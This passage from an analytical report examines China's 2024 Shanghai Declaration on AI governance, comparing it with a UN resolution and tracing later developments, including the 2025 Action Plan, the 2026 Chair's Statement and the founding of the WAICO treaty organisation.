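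The two governments had agreed on the phrase "non-discriminatory business environment", which was already in the American text, but not on what would violate it. Fu used the phrase against the United States on the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution. He criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed in June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. Li used the same language in Shanghai three days later.

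China co-sponsored both UN resolutions, which other governments helped to write and which call for respect for human rights. It left the term "human rights" out of the 2023 Initiative and the declaration, the two texts it controlled.

### What the resolution and the declaration share

The declaration and the UN resolution both favour a people-centred approach, "AI for good", technology transfer, cooperation between rich and developing countries, and more representation for developing countries. But the resolution focuses on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, while the declaration never mentions an AI divide, even though Li proposed closing it that day. The declaration refers to developing countries by name only once, in the clause on their representation and voice. The closest it comes to capacity-building is promising to distribute AI infrastructure fairly and improve AI skills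 "around the world". Xinhua's report of 6 July said the declaration advocated using AI to strengthen developing nations, which describes the resolution better.

Chinese officials linked the resolution to the conference more than to the declaration. Li named the resolution alongside the 2023 Initiative as one of China's contributions to AI governance. New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) reported that Dai Bing, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, gave a special briefing on the resolution during the High-Level Meeting and called it "a milestone in global AI governance". In the published accounts of their remarks, neither man presents the declaration as a way of carrying out the resolution. Two months later, in *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, Ma (2024) described a workshop in Shanghai as "a concrete follow-up" to the resolution. He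 also credited the 2023 Initiative but did not mention the declaration.

Some foreign coverage conflated the declaration with the UN resolution. New Atlas headlined an article mainly about the declaration with the claim that the United States and China agreed that humanity must come first, although the United States had co-sponsored only the resolution.

The phrases shared by the declaration and the UN resolution do not show that the same people wrote both. "People-centred", "AI for good" and the call for developing countries to have more representation were already in the 2023 Initiative, which both sets of drafters could have used. The Initiative did not pair "North-South" with "South-South" cooperation, but that pairing is common in UN texts. Some borrowing was possible, since the resolution's wording was public nine days before the declaration came out. Some coordination is also plausible,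 because the foreign ministry runs China's diplomacy at the UN and co-hosted the Shanghai conference. But Xinhua's account of the resolution's negotiation describes only talks among UN members and does not mention a text for the conference.

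## How was it received abroad, and what followed?

International news coverage of the opening was mostly about Premier Li Qiang's speech and the rivalry between China and the United States. *Chinese premier calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), from the French news agency AFP, quoted Li's appeals for "more open mindsets" and free trade in equipment. As background, it noted that Washington had revoked some chip export licences in April, after the Chinese company Huawei unveiled a computer with Intel AI technology. It did not mention the declaration. *China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, did not mention it either, but this was the AFP story reprinted in a different order, so it is not independent evidence.

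A few specialised outlets covered the text. TechNode and Akin Gump summarised it for business readers, and New Atlas quoted long extracts and compared it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. New Atlas also wrongly called it the first governance guidelines for AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted AI principles in 2019. New Atlas gave China Daily as its source, so even this more detailed coverage depended on Chinese state media.

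No foreign government or international organisation is known to have responded to the declaration, although Chen Jining asked for responses when he released it. This doesn't mean they disapproved. Governments rarely reply to a conference statement they didn't help write, and those that wanted to support China's AI diplomacy that week could co-sponsor its UN resolution instead.

### Open to all, or centred on the state?

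Cai Cuihong made the case for the declaration to foreign readers in September 2024, on the policy website East Asia Forum. Cai argued that competition between countries over AI resources, rules and industries had fragmented global governance. Cai wrote that China's documents, including the declaration, could reduce this fragmentation because they encourage broad participation and do not limit cooperation to "membership". Cai considered China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, but with more emphasis on opposing ideological divisions and respecting each country's path of development.

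The declaration is open to everyone, but it has no membership to restrict. Groups such as the G7 have members partly because those members negotiate commitments with one another. No other government has endorsed the declaration, so it also adds another competing text, at least until governments start using it.

Cai acknowledged that China's AI sector was good at following and scaling up innovations but lacked "breakthrough creativity", and that it was about ten months behind the United States in foundational advances in large language models. Cai added that China's many partnerships abroad focused on research and products rather than rules, and that the country had "long lagged behind" in building international mechanisms. It had no rule-making community comparable to NATO or the Quad, the grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Cai also blamed "ideological biases" for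 making Chinese proposals hard to put into practice.

Others object to the content of China's proposals. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Beijing treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international norms to reflect this. China used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems. According to Basu, it now also tries to shape the rules, through the UN and through training for developing countries. The training has benefits, but it can also spread Chinese technology with political limits built in. For example, Basu says a language model made in China might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.

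In the essay, Basu judges Chinese AI diplomacy as a whole and does not discuss the declaration. Some of the argument still applies, since the declaration calls on countries to respect each other's political systems and omits human rights. But the declaration involves no technology exports and does not require any country to copy Chinese rules. Basu also concedes that the worldwide spread of internet controls mainly reflects domestic politics, which makes it harder to know how much influence Chinese diplomacy has had.

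### Measuring the difference

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance texts and institutions from public documents. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded who may join each one and how much of an organisation it has, such as a secretariat, a budget and voting rules. They also gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven groups of principles, and combined five of these into an index:

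orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that sovereignty, development and openness outweigh rights and safety. A separate breadth score runs from 0 (a narrow club) to 1 (universal membership).

| Text or institution | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
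| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Bletchley Declaration and summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

The Shanghai Declaration was not among the fifteen. It would probably also score above zero, because it gives much space to development and openness and none to human rights. Its five paragraphs on safety and its softer language on sovereignty might put it below the 2023 Initiative.

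The index has a drawback for judging Chinese texts. It subtracts safety from development, so a document that takes both seriously scores lower than one that takes only development seriously. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score individual cases differently and that they have not formally tested whether independent coders would agree. They also compare short statements of purpose with detailed laws. The scores are a reasonable guide to what each text emphasises, but they don't measure what it has achieved.

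### Capacity-building in late 2024

China's first follow-up events were about helping developing countries. In early September 2024, China and the UN held a workshop in Shanghai with lectures on AI trends, industrial uses and governance, as well as site visits and talks with business leaders. Ma announced there that China would host a high-level meeting on capacity-building at the UN later that month.

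On 23 September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the UN's Summit of the Future. Concordia AI reported that the plan covers joint research, exchange programmes, AI literacy and data resources, mainly for the Global South. The plan also supports joint risk assessments and "interoperable" assessment frameworks, which are similar enough for countries to use each other's results. The declaration had only encouraged countries to set up their own testing systems.

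The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair, began in December 2024. A group of friends is an informal circle of UN members that promotes a shared cause. According to Basu, this one is made up of eighty countries and UN entities and holds seminars and other events. Basu also credits the group with proposing the UN resolution of July 2024, but that cannot be right because the group began five months later.

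### The 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025, WAIC released another document, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its preamble repeats the declaration's call for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair, and refers to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had agreed in September 2024.

The plan covers safety in much more detail than the declaration. According to Concordia AI, it includes shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global system for sharing information about threats, emergency response measures, and more research into how AI models work internally. The plan also includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, returning to a subject from the 2023 Initiative that the declaration had dropped.

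Li opened that year's conference by arguing that humanity should always control AI. He also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. Ministers from more than 30 countries and leaders of international organisations met again at the conference, and Ma invited countries to help design the new body. Concordia AI found no immediate results from the meeting and too few details to judge the proposal.

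### The founding of WAICO

The proposal became a treaty a year later, on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cited Reuters.

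The treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organization's tasks include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, building capacity, supporting open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that a council of all members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Members will pay contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals can also give money, with the council's approval.

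The treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that this could allow WAICO to start work with too few members to function as a real international organisation, since two of three members would be enough for a quorum. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had been the first state to ratify and that preparations for the organisation were continuing, Xinhua reported.

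President Xi Jinping also made more concrete promises at the 2026 conference than those in the declaration. China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and install its AI-based weather warning system in 30 countries, Caixin Global reported. It would also set up AI application centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Because these promises include numbers, outsiders can check whether China keeps them.

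### How far does the 2026 Chair's Statement go?

The 2026 conference also produced a 15-point Chair's Statement. In diplomacy, a chair's statement is normally a summary that the host issues without asking the participants to approve it, so the title is clearer about the text's standing than "declaration" was in 2024. The version in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* goes further than the declaration on several risks.

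| Subject | Declaration (2024) | Chair's Statement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A condition on using AI to prevent AI risks | AI should "always" remain under human control |
| Frontier models | Not mentioned | Leading companies should develop them prudently, add guardrails and deploy them safely |
| AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence | Not mentioned | Clear limits on their decisions and behaviour, with tracing and risk alerts |
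| Cyber risks | Strengthen cybersecurity and prevent hacking | Also names threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport |
| Terrorist and criminal use | Prevent it jointly | Also set up global crisis management and emergency response |
| Employment | Monitor and mitigate AI's effects | Also provide training and protect workers' rights and dignity |

The statement returns to the 2023 Initiative's general rule on human control, which the declaration had left out. Its points on frontier models and agents are newer, and they name the companies and products that need safeguards, whereas the declaration referred only to AI in general. But the statement sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assigns no one to check the companies' safeguards.

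The statement does not mention human rights in general, military AI, or biological and chemical weapons. It calls for human control but does not describe how people might lose it.

### Which text do officials credit?

The capacity-building work follows mainly from the UN resolution. Ma presented the Shanghai workshop as a follow-up to it, and the capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends deal with the same subject. The Chair's Statement calls on countries to keep implementing the resolution, which it names in full, but does not mention the Shanghai Declaration.

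Officials have usually cited the 2023 Initiative for other projects. According to Concordia AI, a Chinese standards body issued its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 to help implement the Initiative. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is plausible, since the Initiative had raised the idea of an international AI institution, though within the UN.

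The declaration's influence is easier to see in the wording of later texts. It called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, a phrase missing from the 2023 Initiative. Basu notes that the 2025 Action Plan also uses it. The phrase may have come from the declaration, but Chinese diplomats also use it on other subjects. The Chair's Statement repeats the declaration's call for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, but that call was already in the 2023 Initiative.

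The declaration was the first of the governance documents that WAIC's diplomatic meeting has produced every year since 2024. It may have encouraged the hosts to continue, but nobody involved has described it as the model for the later documents, and a large diplomatic conference would probably have produced a closing text anyway.

### Does WAICO bypass the UN?

WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global pointed out. This seems at odds with the declaration's support for the UN as the "main channel". China says WAICO will support the UN's work. Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported, without naming an official, that the organisation would help carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals and would explore cooperation with the UN. The treaty also lists promoting "convergence" with the UN process as one of WAICO's tasks.

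On paper the two positions are compatible, since the pledge allows for other organisations. The UN already works with many organisations outside its system, and Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that he did not see WAICO as a threat. In Shanghai he insisted that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI and that every nation needs "a seat at the table". WAICO meets that demand better than a closed organisation would because it is open to every state, although its council must approve new members.

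There could still be conflict over capacity-building, WAICO's first priority. The UN has its own capacity-building network, which more than 20 countries including China have joined, and Guterres said the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund. Donors might have to choose between WAICO and the UN. The capacity-building resolution also supports a central UN role in this field, so this is where WAICO's work is most likely to conflict with China's pledge.

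The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, but Magliveras argues that current UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. In the longer term, if WAICO's members agreed on rules of their own, those could become the starting point for UN talks. Basu expects China to build a consensus in WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Guey and colleagues, who call WAICO "a caucus with an address", consider this its most likely role.

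WAICO would fit the "main channel" pledge if it acted as a caucus and left final decisions to the UN, but it would strain the pledge if its members began to treat its standards as a substitute for UN agreements. It is too early to tell which will happen, because WAICO has not yet set any standards.

### Have developing countries backed China's institutions?

In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing had proposed, even though some used Chinese AI products and attended Chinese seminars. This was a fair description at the time, because according to TNW, no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO before the signing in July.

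Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, Xinhua counted 38 founding members. Most of the known signatories are developing countries, as Guey and colleagues had predicted in June. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which includes most rich democracies, but at least Brazil and Serbia are in both.

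Basu's broader claim, that developing countries are unlikely to adopt China's state-centred vision in full, is still plausible. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the capacity-building resolution, nearly four times as many as have signed the WAICO agreement. Signing that agreement also commits a country to little. Xinhua stressed that members could keep cooperating with others and would face no unnecessary restrictions on their AI development.

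Some leaders at the 2026 conference also had practical reasons for taking part. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office for WAICO, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. A government can want these things from China without agreeing with it on censorship or human rights.
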